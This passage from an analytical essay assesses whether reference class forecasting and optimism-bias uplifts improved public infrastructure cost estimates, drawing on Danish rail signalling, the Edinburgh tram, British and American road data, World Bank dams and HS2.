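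At first the work went to plan. In November 2015, almost seven years after the grant, Rail Net Denmark announced that the programme had proved harder than expected. Its chief executive, its chief financial officer and the programme's director resigned soon afterwards. The organisation assured the government that it would still deliver the promised programme on time and within budget. Over the next two years the new managers withdrew that assurance piece by piece. They announced that the programme would use up its entire 4.3 billion kroner reserve and finish at least nine years late, and that they would have to scale it back.

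Themsen concludes that the method neither produced an accurate estimate nor counteracted its users' biases. He explains this with actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats a number as the joint product of the people, documents and tools that went into making it. On this view, the record of past projects is not neutral, because planners, consultants and ministries have to agree on which projects count as similar and what belongs in the estimate, and each brings interests to the negotiation. Themsen argues that such biases are unavoidable, because a project would never come into view without somebody's interests, and he calls attempts to remove them futile.

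How strongly the case supports this depends partly on what failed. Themsen reports that the programme used up its reserve, which was equal to 18% of the grant and meant for unexpected problems, but does not report that it cost more than parliament had granted. The clear failures were in schedule and scope, and correcting the cost estimate would not have prevented either. Under Themsen's stricter test, a budget is accurate only if the project keeps to it without changing its specifications or schedule. The programme failed this test, which seems the right one for a government that wants to know what it is buying.

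A single overrun, however, is weak evidence about the method. If a forecaster sets perfectly calibrated P80 budgets, one project in five will still exceed its budget. If a second forecaster's budgets are labelled P80 but are really P50, half of the projects will. One overrun is therefore 2.5 times as likely under the second forecaster as under the first, which is a reason for suspicion but not much more. If five or more projects out of ten went over budget, we could be fairly sure that the budgets were too low, because a calibrated forecaster would have that many overruns only about 3% of the time. The Danish case also has no comparison, because nobody knows what Rail Net Denmark would have estimated without a reference class. That figure might well have been lower still.

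The argument that correction is futile is also flawed because it uses "bias" in two senses. In actor-network theory, a bias is any point of view shaped by interests, while in project appraisal it is a tendency for estimates to miss in one direction. Even if every estimate is biased in the first sense, officials may still be able to measure and reduce bias in the second. For example, if a shopkeeper's scales always read 10% too heavy, the readings are easy to correct whatever the shopkeeper's motives.

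Supporters of reference class forecasting have argued that it bypasses human judgement. One case can disprove a general claim like this, and Themsen's gives good reason to doubt it. He describes his article as the first empirical account of how people make a budget with the method, since earlier studies had developed the idea or compared budgets with final costs. Cantarelli and colleagues place his result beside a larger number of studies that favour the method. But most of those studies measure the accuracy of researchers' own calculations, while Themsen studied what happens when the organisation that wants the project does the calculating.

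### Claiming that risks are managed

Under the Treasury's rules, the most direct way for a British project team to shrink its uplift is to claim that it has dealt with the causes of past overruns. Teams have an incentive to make this claim because a high uplift can block approval. A team that honestly leaves its uplift at 66% may lose a project that would have gone ahead if the team had reported good risk management.

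The Treasury's latest example reduces the uplift by too much. A project has an estimated cost of £100 million and an uplift of £66 million. The team spends £10 million to prevent a risk that would add £30 million if it happened. The Treasury subtracts the full £30 million from the uplift, so the total, including the £10 million spent on prevention, falls from £166 million to £146 million. But the uplift is an average over past projects, including those where this risk never occurred. If the risk had a one in three chance of happening, preventing it saves £10 million on average, so the uplift should fall only to £56 million and the total should stay at £166 million. The Treasury's method treats a possible loss as a certain one, and a team that listed three preventable risks of £22 million each could use it to remove the uplift altogether.

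Independent verification is the main protection against this. The Treasury asks for it in older guidance that still applies, but does not repeat the requirement in the 2026 *Green Book*'s section on optimism bias. Verification is also difficult in principle. Cantarelli and colleagues find no statistical basis for judging whether a team has mitigated enough risks to justify a particular percentage.

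Edinburgh's first tram line is an example of a project given credit for risk management that never took place. The council's company, tie Limited, planned to finish the design before agreeing a price with the builders, and to have other contractors move the pipes and cables before the main work began. In return, it expected the builders to accept most of the remaining risks. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias*, the risk allowance in the final business case of December 2007 was based on this plan working, yet tie had already acknowledged in the October version that the design would not be ready.

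Somebody then suggested adding £25 million to cover changes between the preliminary and final designs. Mr McGarrity, who worked on the project for tie, responded, "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE, WHAT ADDITIONAL £25 M???" The company rejected the addition because its staff believed they had negotiated an agreement that passed the design risk to the builders, but the contract left almost all of that risk with tie.

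The inquiry treated this as a failure to understand the contract and did not find that anyone had invented the mitigation to obtain approval. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that officials should be suspicious of all such reductions, because nobody can test a risk strategy while the project is still being planned. The line overran its budget by 52% after adjusting for inflation. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*, the council will spend more than £1,043 million including the later extension, which completed the route as first planned, nearly double the original estimate of £545 million.

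### Replacing the uplift with the project's own risk analysis

The *Green Book* expects appraisers to rely less on the uplift as they identify and prevent a project's specific risks. This makes sense if the team's own analysis is reliable. If it isn't, the guidance allows the inside view to gradually replace the outside view.

In Edinburgh, the risk allowance came from tie's own quantified risk assessment. The company counted only the risk it expected to remain after its planned precautions, and chose the P90 value, the allowance that should be enough in 90% of cases. This came to just under £49 million of the £498 million total. Three years earlier, Arup's review of the second tram line had added 57% to give only an 80% chance of staying within budget.

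The choice of P90 made the allowance look cautious, since most construction clients would accept P80 or less. A government review team called tie's monitoring of risks "impressive". But Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, objected that the 12% allowance in the draft business case was too small. The company replied that the figure came from its risk analysis, and that Transport Scotland's advisers had accepted it a year before.

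The worst error concerned the cost of moving the pipes and cables. In December 2007 tie expected to pay about £51.5 million for this work and allowed a further £11.5 million for risk. By the time it signed the main contract, it had reduced the allowance to £8.5 million. The work overran by about £50 million.

The 90% applied only to the risks on tie's list. A risk manager told the inquiry that the allowance was not meant to cover the contracts failing to work as intended, and the inquiry thought this reasonable, since it was a matter for lawyers. But the 90% therefore held only if the contracts worked. Suppose they had a 60% chance of working and the allowance was sure to be too small if they failed. The true chance of staying within the allowance would have been 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. A council reading "P90" could easily have missed this, because the calculation itself was correct.

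An earlier business case for the trams, from 2005, was similarly overconfident. The team claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within the available funding, when data it had access to at the time suggested a 20% risk of exceeding it. Flyvbjerg and Budzier conclude that the risk analysis seems to have increased the optimism instead of reducing it. They have an interest in saying so, as advocates of a rival method, but the inquiry also found parts of the allowance "wholly inadequate". The inquiry was more concerned that tie cut the allowance in the five months after December 2007, and did not criticise how tie had calculated it that month. A funder must have enough money for the whole estimate, including the allowance, before work can start, so cutting the allowance is one way to make a project look affordable.

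Officials can also use both methods. For the high-speed railway HS2, the transport ministry compared a forecast based on 526 finished projects with the company's risk analysis. In 2020 it settled on a range of £35 billion to £45 billion for the first phase. Using both methods can expose an implausibly low risk analysis, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each.

### Choosing a favourable reference class

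An appraiser can also obtain a smaller uplift by comparing the project with cases that went well. Cantarelli and colleagues report warnings from several researchers that forecasters may pick too few cases, or cases that are too favourable. These warnings are predictions, and showing that officials had done this would require evidence that they considered a set of cases with worse outcomes and rejected it because it gave a larger uplift.

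Officials can lower the uplift by how they classify a building, because the Treasury sets it at 24% for standard buildings and 51% for non-standard ones. Under the guidance, an appraiser classifies a mixed building by its dominant character, unless the other part makes up more than 35% of it, in which case the appraiser can blend the two percentages. A building that is 34% non-standard therefore receives an uplift of 24%, while one that is 36% non-standard can receive a blended uplift of 34%. On a £100 million estimate, reclassifying those two percentage points of the building as standard lowers the uplift by about £10 million. The appraiser decides the split by judgement, and the Treasury does not apply the 35% limit strictly, since in its own worked example it blends the percentages for a building that is only 30% non-standard.

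The 2026 preference for a department's own record could give officials a similar way round the correction. A department knows its past projects better than the Treasury does, so its figures may be more relevant. But it also chooses which of those projects count as similar, and it may have only a few. If an outside body chose the comparison projects before the department made its estimate, that would remove most of the temptation to pick favourable ones.

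### Lowering the first estimate

If a sponsor knows that officials will add 57% to its estimate, it can submit a lower one. Suppose a railway will cost £157 million and the sponsor believes it can win approval only at £100 million. Before the rule, it submitted £100 million. Under the rule, it submits £64 million and the official adds 57%. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the correction has had no effect because the corrected estimate is again about £100 million.

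Updating the uplift from the new results would make things worse. The railway has now overrun its first estimate by almost 150%, so analysts would raise the uplift to match. The next sponsor with the same kind of railway would then submit about £41 million and overrun it by almost 290%. Each revision would give sponsors a reason to submit lower estimates. Honest sponsors would suffer most, because officials would apply the higher uplift to estimates that didn't need it.

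Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies warning that sponsors may do this, but those studies don't report actual cases. The available data on overruns can't settle the matter. The median overrun on railways was lower in the British transport ministry's 2020 figures than in its 2004 figures, whereas it would have risen if this behaviour had been escalating. But most of those projects were outside Britain, and many came before the rule. A proper test would compare British projects' uncorrected estimates with their final costs, before and after 2003.

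A sponsor can understate the base estimate only so far. A railway priced at a third of the cost per mile of any earlier line would attract attention, and an official who knows typical unit costs could reject the base estimate before applying any correction. Understating it is therefore most likely to work for unusual projects, which have no comparable unit costs.

### Spending the contingency, or delivering less

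Flyvbjerg warned in 2004 that managers might spend a larger budget simply because it was available. Final costs would then rise to meet the corrected estimate, making it look accurate even though it had been too high. The British, Danish and Norwegian rules all respond by withholding money from managers. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues later proposed several layers of contingency funds, which managers could draw on only after showing that a real risk had materialised.

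The idea that generous budgets cause extra spending also remains a prediction. The Danish programme spent its whole reserve, but it was in serious difficulty and would probably have needed the money anyway. To test the idea, researchers would need to compare similar projects whose managers had easier or harder access to their reserves.

Managers can also protect a budget by finishing late or by building less. The Danish programme did both, whether or not anyone intended it as a way of meeting the target. A rule that corrects only cost estimates will not detect this. NASA's joint requirement for cost and schedule partly addresses the problem, because managers cannot raise confidence in a budget by setting an unrealistic timetable. However, a spacecraft that launches on time and within budget may still carry fewer instruments than its designers promised.

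## Did estimates become more accurate?

Estimates may improve even if officials dilute the correction. The most direct test so far is Park (2021), *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, which compared the budgets of 39 large British transport projects with their final costs. The government approved all of them after the Treasury's rule took effect in 2003, and they were finished before 2019. On average they overran by 5%. For the years before the rule, Park used the average overrun of 38% that Mott MacDonald had found for large public projects.

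Park also collected data on 68 American transport projects from the same period, whose planners had not used reference class forecasting. The British planners set their budgets at P50, so about 50% of their projects should have stayed within budget, and 62% did. The American planners set theirs at P70, so about 70% should have, but only 53% did. Park concludes that the method "has attained the promised success".

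The fall from 38% to 5% is much weaker evidence of improved accuracy than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. If they were comparable, the fall would mean that the rule removed nearly all of a large bias and that workarounds did little harm.

### Two different starting points

Park had to take the earlier figure from another source because British departments no longer had the documents for projects from before 2003. They keep project records for about six years after the last entry.

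Mott MacDonald measured most conventionally funded projects from a strategic or outline business case, when much of the design was still undecided. Park measured from the approval of construction, after the design was complete, and acknowledges that much of the growth in costs happens before then. A bypass first priced at £100 million, approved at £130 million and built for £137 million would have overrun by 37% from the first estimate but only 5% from the approved budget. This difference in starting points could account for the whole improvement, even if planners' estimates became no more accurate.

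Contingency also makes the comparison harder. Park's budgets include it, but Mott MacDonald sometimes couldn't tell whether its figures did. If some of the earlier estimates left contingency out, their overruns will look larger than Park's for that reason alone.

The firm also thought that well-managed civil engineering projects could keep overruns to between 3% and 6%, measured from the award of the contract. Those were targets, so they don't show how accurate estimates were before the rule. But Park's 5% is within the range that the Treasury's own advisers thought possible before the rule existed, when overruns were measured from that late stage.

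The mix of projects also differs. Of Park's 39 British projects, 35 are roads, while the earlier sample included hospitals, prisons and IT systems. Comparing roads with roads doesn't reduce the apparent improvement, because the earlier average for standard civil engineering, the class that covers most new roads, was 44%. But according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier, that class contained three projects, two bypasses and a stretch of motorway. Three roads are too few to establish how accurate British road estimates were before 2003.

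Several other problems also favour the rule:

- Mott MacDonald saw estimates improving during the 20 years before the rule. A simple before-and-after comparison credits the rule with any improvement that was already under way.
- Park counted only projects that were finished by 2019. A project approved in 2012 that ran badly late would still have been under construction, and late projects tend to be expensive.
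- Park's test treats the 38% as an exact number, although it is an average of 50 very different projects. Allowing for this would probably not remove so large a gap, but it would make the result less certain.

Cancelled projects are missing too, and Park notes that these include many of the worst. The earlier study also covered only completed projects, so this omission distorts the comparison only if the rule changed how many projects the government cancelled.

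### How much of the fall survives?

The figures Flyvbjerg produced for the transport ministry in 2004 are a fairer starting point, because he measured overruns from the decision to build. The median road in his sample overran by 15%, while the median British road in Park's sample finished about 6% under budget, which is still a fall of about 21 percentage points.

The uplift itself could account for most of the improvement. If officials add 15% to every road budget, a road that would have overrun by 15% finishes on budget, even if its engineers estimate as they did before. The remaining 6-point gap is small enough to be due to chance. Park's figures imply that 24 of the 39 British projects stayed within budget. If each had an even chance of doing so, a result at least that good would occur about one time in ten.

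None of this would count against the rule, since the Treasury introduced uplifts to make budgets more accurate. But nobody knows how many of the 39 budgets contained an uplift. Park assumes that every British project used reference class forecasting, yet the transport ministry now requires uplifts only in the economic case, not in the budget. Edinburgh's 2007 tram budget had no separate uplift. If many of Park's budgets were like that, something other than the correction kept them accurate, such as better risk analysis or tighter contracts.

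The evidence therefore supports only the narrower finding that British transport budgets approved after 2003 were about right on average, measured from the approval of construction. The rule may have helped, but far less than the full 33-point fall can be credited to it.

### The American comparison

The comparison with the United States avoids the worst of these problems because Park measured both groups from a similar stage and included contingency in both.

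| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 39 | 68 |
| Intended chance of staying within budget | 50% | 70% |
| Share that stayed within budget | 62% | 53% |
| Mean overrun | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Median overrun | −4.8% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of overruns | 39.7 points | 27.2 points |
| Largest overrun | 176% | 127% |

The American budgets were clearly too low for their stated probability. If each project had a 70% chance of staying within budget, this many would overrun in only about two of every thousand samples of this size. The British projects stayed within budget at least as often as their stated probability implied, which is the best evidence in Park's article that the British approach produces reliable probabilities.

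Park's comparison doesn't show that the rule caused the difference. It includes no American figures from before 2003, so British budgets may already have been better calibrated than American ones. The countries also differ in how they fund roads, write contracts and decide what to build.

To compare the size of the overruns, Park estimated what the British budgets would have been at P70, which made them roughly 10% larger. The average British project came in 4.7% under this hypothetical budget, while the average American project overran its budget by 7.7%. Park reports a p-value of 0.032 for this difference, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. The p-value is 0.036 for conventionally funded projects and 0.085 for roads.

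However, these three p-values don't appear to come from the same kind of test. Recalculating from the published means and standard deviations gives the first two only with a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the expected direction, and the third only with a two-sided test. If all three tests are two-sided, the p-values are about 0.06, 0.07 and 0.09. None meets Park's 5% threshold, so the evidence that British overruns were smaller is suggestive at most.

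Park also uses the results to settle a disagreement between Kahneman and Flyvbjerg. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that reference class forecasting has little potential where political pressure is the main cause of error. Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it also works against deliberate distortion if an independent agency carries out the check, because it relies on past results instead of the planner's judgement.

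Park sides with Kahneman, partly because privately financed projects show a contrasting pattern, with their average overrun rising from 1% to 9% after 2003. Park argues that private investors had never had much reason to make overly optimistic forecasts, so the rule had little to correct. But the earlier study included only eleven such projects and the later one eight. They are also the only group that Mott MacDonald measured from a full business case, which is much closer to Park's own starting point. The simpler explanation is that conventionally funded projects seemed to improve because their starting point moved, which it barely did for privately financed ones.

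Kahneman's condition was also not met in much of Britain, where the department that wants a project calculates its own correction. Even if estimates had clearly become more accurate, that would not have shown that the method works against deliberate distortion, because nobody knows how much of the original error was deliberate.

### A better average or a better estimate?

An uplift can remove the average error without making individual estimates more reliable. Suppose planners estimate that two roads will cost £100 million each, and the roads end up costing £90 million and £150 million. The estimates miss by £10 million and £50 million, and are £20 million too low on average. A 20% uplift raises both estimates to £120 million, which removes the average error. But one estimate is now £30 million too high and the other £30 million too low, so the average size of the miss is £30 million, the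 same as before the uplift.

Park's data fit this pattern. The average British overrun was small, but individual projects ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The British results were more widely spread than the American ones, although Park writes that the method gives greater "forecasting stability" than the traditional approach.

One British road project overran by 176%. Without it, the average British overrun falls from 5.3% to under 1%, and the standard deviation falls from 40 percentage points to 28. Without the worst American project, the American standard deviation falls to 23. British estimates may therefore have been no less reliable than American ones, but there is no sign that they were more reliable.

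Estimates that are right on average may be good enough for a ministry with hundreds of roads, but a council building its only tram line needs to know whether that line will overrun by 176%.

### Small railway works

In a larger British study, *Optimism Bias Study* (2017), De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues worked with Network Rail to compare forecast and final costs on 2,050 railway projects. The forecasts already included allowances for risk. Network Rail's guidelines called for planners to add a fixed percentage to the most likely cost early in planning, and to use the average result of a risk analysis later. Even with these allowances, final costs were on average 7% higher than forecast.

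| Planning stage | Allowance under the guidelines | Average remaining overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the output | 60% | 3% |
| Feasibility | 40% | 17% |
| Choosing an option | Risk analysis | 18% |
| Developing that option | Risk analysis | 9% |
| Detailed design | Risk analysis | 4% |

At the first stage, 78% of projects cost no more than forecast, and only 5% exceeded the forecast by more than 50%. These results support the idea that a simple allowance can bring estimates close to final costs on average.

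They apply mainly to small jobs, though. The median project cost £509,000, and three-quarters were renewals of existing track, signals and structures. Network Rail had done similar work many times, which is when past errors should be most informative. Projects that involved a consortium of contractors overran by an average of 12%, while simpler ones came in exactly on target.

The researchers also removed every record with an overrun above 500% or an underrun above 50%, because they believed these reflected data errors or major changes of scope. Some of the removed records may have been real failures. In the remaining data, 26% of projects cost exactly what Network Rail had forecast at the first stage. Building work is rarely so predictable, so some of those forecasts may have been final costs entered in the wrong place.

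The study left out the railway's largest current upgrades because, the Department for Transport explained, they were unfinished and had no final costs to compare. These were also the projects in trouble, and Network Rail's *Hendy report*, a review of that investment programme, listed "over optimism on costs and timescales" among the causes, along with inadequate planning and changes in scope. The department planned to tell appraisers of large or complicated railway projects to contact it and look for better evidence instead of relying on the new percentages.

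De Reyck and colleagues recommend adding 64% to planners' earliest uncorrected estimates, which is almost the same as the 66% that Mott MacDonald found for difficult engineering projects in 2002. This similarity can't show whether planners' estimates had improved since 2003, because the 64% comes mostly from an assumption. Network Rail had recorded only the total of each estimate and its allowance, so the researchers recovered the uncorrected estimates by assuming that planners had added the standard 60% or 40%.

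De Reyck and colleagues advise using uplifts only in the early stages and replacing them later with risk analysis, which can take account of what planners have learned about the project. They add that Network Rail's risk analysis wasn't yet good enough, because its estimators gave ranges that were too narrow. In their results, the crude 60% allowance at the first stage left an average error of 3%, while risk analysis at the third stage left 18%. The two figures describe mostly different projects, since 1,685 of the projects had a forecast from only one stage, but they don't support the view that a more detailed method is automatically less biased. The transport ministry's guidance for planners, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, is more cautious and says that some general uplift remains necessary even when planners have identified the risks well.

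### The Edinburgh tram

The forecast for Edinburgh's first tram line fell far short even after planners applied an official correction. Flyvbjerg and Budzier traced it through successive business cases. In 2005 the planners chose the Treasury's 44% correction for standard civil engineering over the 66% for difficult projects. They argued that the higher figure didn't reflect 40 years of British experience with light rail, although the 44% came entirely from the three road projects. They then reduced it to 24%, citing progress in managing the 237 risks they had identified.

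The corrected estimate was £484 million. With the full 66% uplift, it would have been about £650 million. In 2006 the planners dropped the uplift and relied on the project's own risk analysis. The line overran its eventual budget by 52% after adjusting for inflation.

The transport ministry's P80 uplift for rail (57%) would have just covered an overrun of that size, but its P50 uplift (40%) would not have. However, the line that opened was shorter than the council had planned, so even the P80 budget would probably have been too small for the whole route.

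The planners had compared their project with only seven others, all light-rail schemes in Britain and Ireland, and none of those had overrun by more than 25%. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had records of 63 light-rail projects, and about 6% of those had overrun by 143% or more. If 6% of projects overrun by that much, a sample of seven will include none of them about two-thirds of the time. The planners could therefore have taken the outside view in good faith and still missed the worst outcomes.

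The full uplift would have brought the Edinburgh estimate much closer to the outcome, but one project can't show that the same uplift would be right for others. Edinburgh is better evidence of what happens when planners dilute a correction.

### What hindcasts can test

Most of the remaining evidence comes from hindcasts, in which researchers test the method on finished projects. They calculate an uplift from past projects, add it to the original estimate for another finished project, and check whether the result is closer to the final cost.

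The results are mostly favourable. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a test by Bayram and Al-Jibouri, who found that uplifts made cost forecasts more accurate for 420 public buildings in Turkey. Liu and colleagues calculated uplifts from 30 large Chinese bridges and applied them to the Hangzhou Bay Bridge, which brought the estimate closer to the bridge's actual cost.

Uplifts help less where the original estimates are already good. Fridgeirsson examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no urgent need for reference class forecasting, because the road administration's forecasts worked well enough. Lordan-Perret and colleagues studied the decommissioning of nine American nuclear plants and found that traditional methods could do better at moderate confidence levels, while reference class forecasting tended to do better for funders who wanted high certainty.

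In the Turkish data, reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts before the design existed, but other statistical methods did better afterwards. This fits the advice to rely on uplifts early and on project details later. Those other methods were also built from past projects, so the result doesn't show that a sponsor's own risk analysis can safely replace uplifts.

A hindcast tests the arithmetic of a correction by checking whether the errors on one group of projects resemble those on another, but it can't test how people behave once they know a correction is coming. The Turkish estimators had no reason to submit lower figures in anticipation of an uplift, nobody had to persuade a ministry that a difficult building was a standard one, and no council had to find the extra money. Park makes the related objection that hindcasts use only projects already approved, funded and completed,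 whereas the method is meant for decisions about an uncertain future.

A successful hindcast is still useful. If an uplift can't improve old estimates that nobody had adjusted to defeat it, officials have little reason to expect it to improve new ones. But success on old estimates doesn't show that the uplift will work on new ones, because sponsors can try to evade it when they prepare them.

### The balance of the evidence

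Cantarelli and colleagues judged the results of the 61 studies they reviewed to be generally positive, with important caveats. Many of the favourable studies are hindcasts, simulations or proposals for combining the method with others. Of the studies the review summarises in detail, only Park's and Themsen's appear to examine how budgets turned out after organisations had adopted the method.

Park and Themsen reach opposite conclusions, but both could be right. Park found that budgets were about right on average, while Themsen followed a single Danish programme and concluded that the method had not made its cost estimate more accurate. Budgets can be right on average even when some are far too low, and Park's sample includes a road that cost nearly three times its budget.

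In their review, Cantarelli and colleagues also overstate the strength of Park's results. They write that Park found substantial benefits "particularly in highways", but the difference between Britain and the United States was smallest for roads, and Park reported that this difference was not statistically significant at the usual level.

The studies make it likely that an uplift based on past projects improves the average estimate where errors have consistently run in one direction. The evidence that it does so when the uplift is mandatory and sponsors can respond to the rule is much weaker, and comes mainly from Park's 39 projects. There is little evidence that the British rule made individual estimates more reliable.

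A better test would compare projects from the same planning stage, before and after the rule, in Britain and in a country without one. It would also need three separate figures for each project: the planners' uncorrected estimate, the uplift and the contingency. With only the total, researchers can't tell whether planners became more realistic or officials added more money to the same optimistic figures. De Reyck and colleagues asked Network Rail to start recording its adjustments separately, but the documents for British projects from before 2003 are gone. A regulator that required AI developers to correct their risk estimates could avoid this problem by collecting both the original and the corrected figures from the day the rule took effect, and ideally for some time before.

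## Did the corrections change which projects went ahead?

A more accurate estimate is useful only if someone acts on it. A correction can stop a project by making it fail a required test, such as a rule that benefits must exceed costs. It can also change how ministers rank projects when they can't afford them all.

A uniform uplift has less effect on rankings than on pass marks. Suppose a ministry adds 50% to the estimated costs of three railways:

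| Railway | Benefits | Estimated cost | Benefit-cost ratio | Corrected cost | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £240 million | £100 million | 2.4 | £150 million | 1.6 |
| B | £480 million | £300 million | 1.6 | £450 million | 1.1 |
| C | £120 million | £100 million | 1.2 | £150 million | 0.8 |

Railway C's costs now exceed its benefits, so a ministry that requires a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1 rejects it. But the ranking stays the same, because the uplift divides every ratio by 1.5. A ministry that planned to build only the highest-ranked of the three still builds A, even if A's estimate is the least reliable.

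The order can change if the ministry ranks projects by benefits minus costs. On that measure, B starts ahead of A, with £180 million against £140 million, but ends behind it, with £30 million against £90 million, because the uplift adds more pounds to a more expensive project. The order can also change when projects receive different uplifts. With the 2004 median uplifts of 40% for rail and 15% for roads, a railway's ratio would fall from 2.2 to 1.6, while a road's would fall only from 2.0 to 1.7. A fixed budget has much the same effect as a pass mark. With £600 million, the ministry could afford all three railways at their original estimates but only A and B at the corrected ones.

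Nobody appears to have counted how many British projects did not go ahead because of an uplift. A full count would have to include proposals that sponsors dropped before submitting them. Researchers have instead studied how a correction would have affected projects that were built.

### Good dams and bad dams

Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, studied 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and built between 1975 and 2015. They examined how reference class forecasting could have changed the Bank's decisions, then used the projects' actual results to work out whether the changes would have been improvements.

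The correction would have stopped some of the Bank's dams whose costs turned out to exceed their benefits. But it would also have stopped dams that proved worthwhile, and the benefits lost on those would have been larger than the losses avoided on the bad ones.

The reason seems to be that the main errors were in the forecasts of benefits. Jenkins and colleagues found that errors in a dam's estimated net value were strongly correlated with errors in its estimated benefits, and only weakly with errors in its estimated cost. Suppose planners estimate that a dam will cost $100 million and bring benefits of $140 million. A 50% uplift raises the estimated cost to $150 million, so the Bank rejects the dam. If built, it would have cost $130 million and brought benefits of $200 million. A second dam has the same estimated cost but forecast benefits of $200 million. These exceed the uplifted cost,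 so the Bank approves it. The dam comes in on budget but brings benefits of only $80 million. The Bank has rejected a worthwhile dam and approved one that loses money, even though the first dam's cost was underestimated.

Large dams can also be worth building even when they cost well above their estimates. In a related working paper, Baurzhan and Olasehinde-Williams estimate that World Bank hydropower projects earned a real return of 15.4% a year, before counting environmental benefits. When most proposed projects are worth building, the ones a stricter test rejects will mostly be projects that should have gone ahead.

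The study was unlikely to find the correction useful because all 57 dams had been financed and built. In this sample, a higher cost estimate could only remove projects from the list, not help the Bank choose a better dam over a worse one. The net loss would also have been smaller if the Bank had lent the money to other worthwhile projects. But the study does show that a more realistic cost estimate can lead to worse decisions if the benefit estimate is left uncorrected or the pass mark is badly set.

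### Do biased forecasts make appraisal useless?

Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester argued in 2021 that conventional appraisals typically overstate benefit-cost ratios by 50% to 200%. If so, a project with a reported ratio of 2 has a true ratio between 0.7 and 1.3, so the appraisal hardly helps anyone decide whether to build it.

*Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) tested this claim on 574 transport projects financed by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. For the 449 projects with both figures available, it compared the rate of return to society that the bank forecast with the rate the bank calculated about a year after the work ended. Costs were about 11% above forecast on average, but traffic was also slightly higher than forecast, and the errors largely offset each other. The average return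 did not differ significantly from the forecast in any of the groups compared. The share of projects that failed to earn the required return ranged from about 1% of the Asian Development Bank's roads to 16% of its railways, ports and airports.

These results are less reassuring than the averages suggest. Among the World Bank's railways, ports and airports, 64% of projects did worse than forecast, so the typical estimate was still optimistic. The later return is also partly a forecast, since most of a road's traffic is still to come when it has been open for a year. The banks calculate both the original and later returns themselves. Their projects rarely include high-speed railways, which tend to have the largest overruns.

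Parra López's data show that a correction borrowed from the wrong reference class can lead officials to reject many good projects. He applied Flyvbjerg's average errors for railways, a 41% cost overrun and a 33% benefit shortfall, to the banks' non-road projects. This implied that 41% of the World Bank's projects and 60% of the Asian Development Bank's would fail to earn the required return. The actual shares were about 8% and 16%. Even if the correction had caught every failure, roughly three-quarters or more of the projects it rejected would have earned the required return.

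A higher approval threshold can have the same drawback. For the Inter-American Development Bank's roads, Parra López found that raising the required return from 12% to 15% would have excluded several worthwhile road sections and none of the failures. Only about three of the 69 sections failed, which is too few to support a general conclusion, but the result is consistent with the hydropower study, where the bad projects also did not look bad beforehand.

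Parra López attributes the banks' accuracy to their separation of roles. A government proposes a project, but the bank appraises it, reviews the result and considers that government's past performance when it next applies. He doubts that uplifts can fix deliberate distortion, because they don't change what the sponsor stands to gain. The ways round the British rule are consistent with that doubt. He acknowledges, however, that nobody has shown that separating the roles is what makes the banks accurate.

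### HS2

High Speed Two (HS2), a railway under construction between London and Birmingham, shows how little a correction can matter when ministers want a project. In 2022 prices, the estimate for this first phase rose from £21.6 billion in 2012 to £33.4 billion in 2015 and £46.3 billion in 2020, according to figures in *What went wrong with HS2* (2025). The estimate had more than doubled before the government allowed main construction to begin.

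In *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making*, Moran and Shreedhar (2024) report that HS2's planners added the Treasury's uplifts for optimism bias, then reduced them for risks they were managing. The estimate for the main civil engineering work still rose from £5.8 billion to £10.7 billion by 2020. This 85% increase exceeds the Treasury's highest uplift for civil engineering, which is 66%. Moran and Shreedhar conclude that the reductions reintroduced optimism, and recommend ending them.

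Some of that increase came from changes to the railway itself. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, said in a report carried by Rail Business Daily that commitments made to Parliament, such as longer tunnels and noise barriers, had added to the cost. It also criticised the transport ministry and HS2 Ltd, the public company building the line, for not openly recognising the risks from the start.

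The government approved construction of HS2 in 2020, although ministers had ample warning about its cost and value for money. In HS2 Ltd's *HS2 chairman's stocktake*, the company's chairman called the budget and schedule unrealistic, though he also thought the benefits had been understated. The ministry's cost range of £35 billion to £45 billion, in 2019 prices, already drew on the record of finished projects. The Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 2a revised delivery arrangements* (2021) records that the April 2020 business case gave a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2 for the first phase and a short extension north. *Number crunching through the HS2 Phase One business case* (Forster, 2020) reported that a conventional appraisal rated the first phase as low value for money, but that the ministry believed this rating was incomplete. The government had already reconfirmed HS2 as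 its policy after an independent review.

At a benefit-cost ratio of 1.2, a 20% rise in costs would have wiped out the expected net benefit. Even a correction far too small to predict the final cost could therefore have shown that the railway was not worth building on the conventional measure. But no rule required ministers to reject a project with a ratio below 1, and they had already shown they would accept a low one.

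The cost has since roughly doubled again. In May 2026 the ministry put it at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026). That is £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion in the 2019 prices used for the earlier range. Adding the ministry's 60% P80 uplift for rail to the bottom of the 2020 range gives only £56 billion, even on top of any allowance the range already contained. The first trains are due between 2036 and 2039, and services on the whole line between 2040 and 2043. These figures are highly uncertain, and the ministry expects to have a firm baseline in spring 2027.

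Official reviews attribute HS2's rising cost to more than optimistic estimates. In *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament*, the transport secretary (Alexander, 2026) attributed two-thirds of the latest increase to necessary work missing from the original plan, underestimation and inefficient delivery, and the other third to inflation. A 2025 review by James Stewart found that managers had put the schedule before cost and lacked a culture of reducing costs, according to Rail Engineer's *HS2 reset*. A larger uplift in 2020 would have given ministers a better idea of the cost, but it would not have improved how the contracts were managed.

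### Why a late correction changes little

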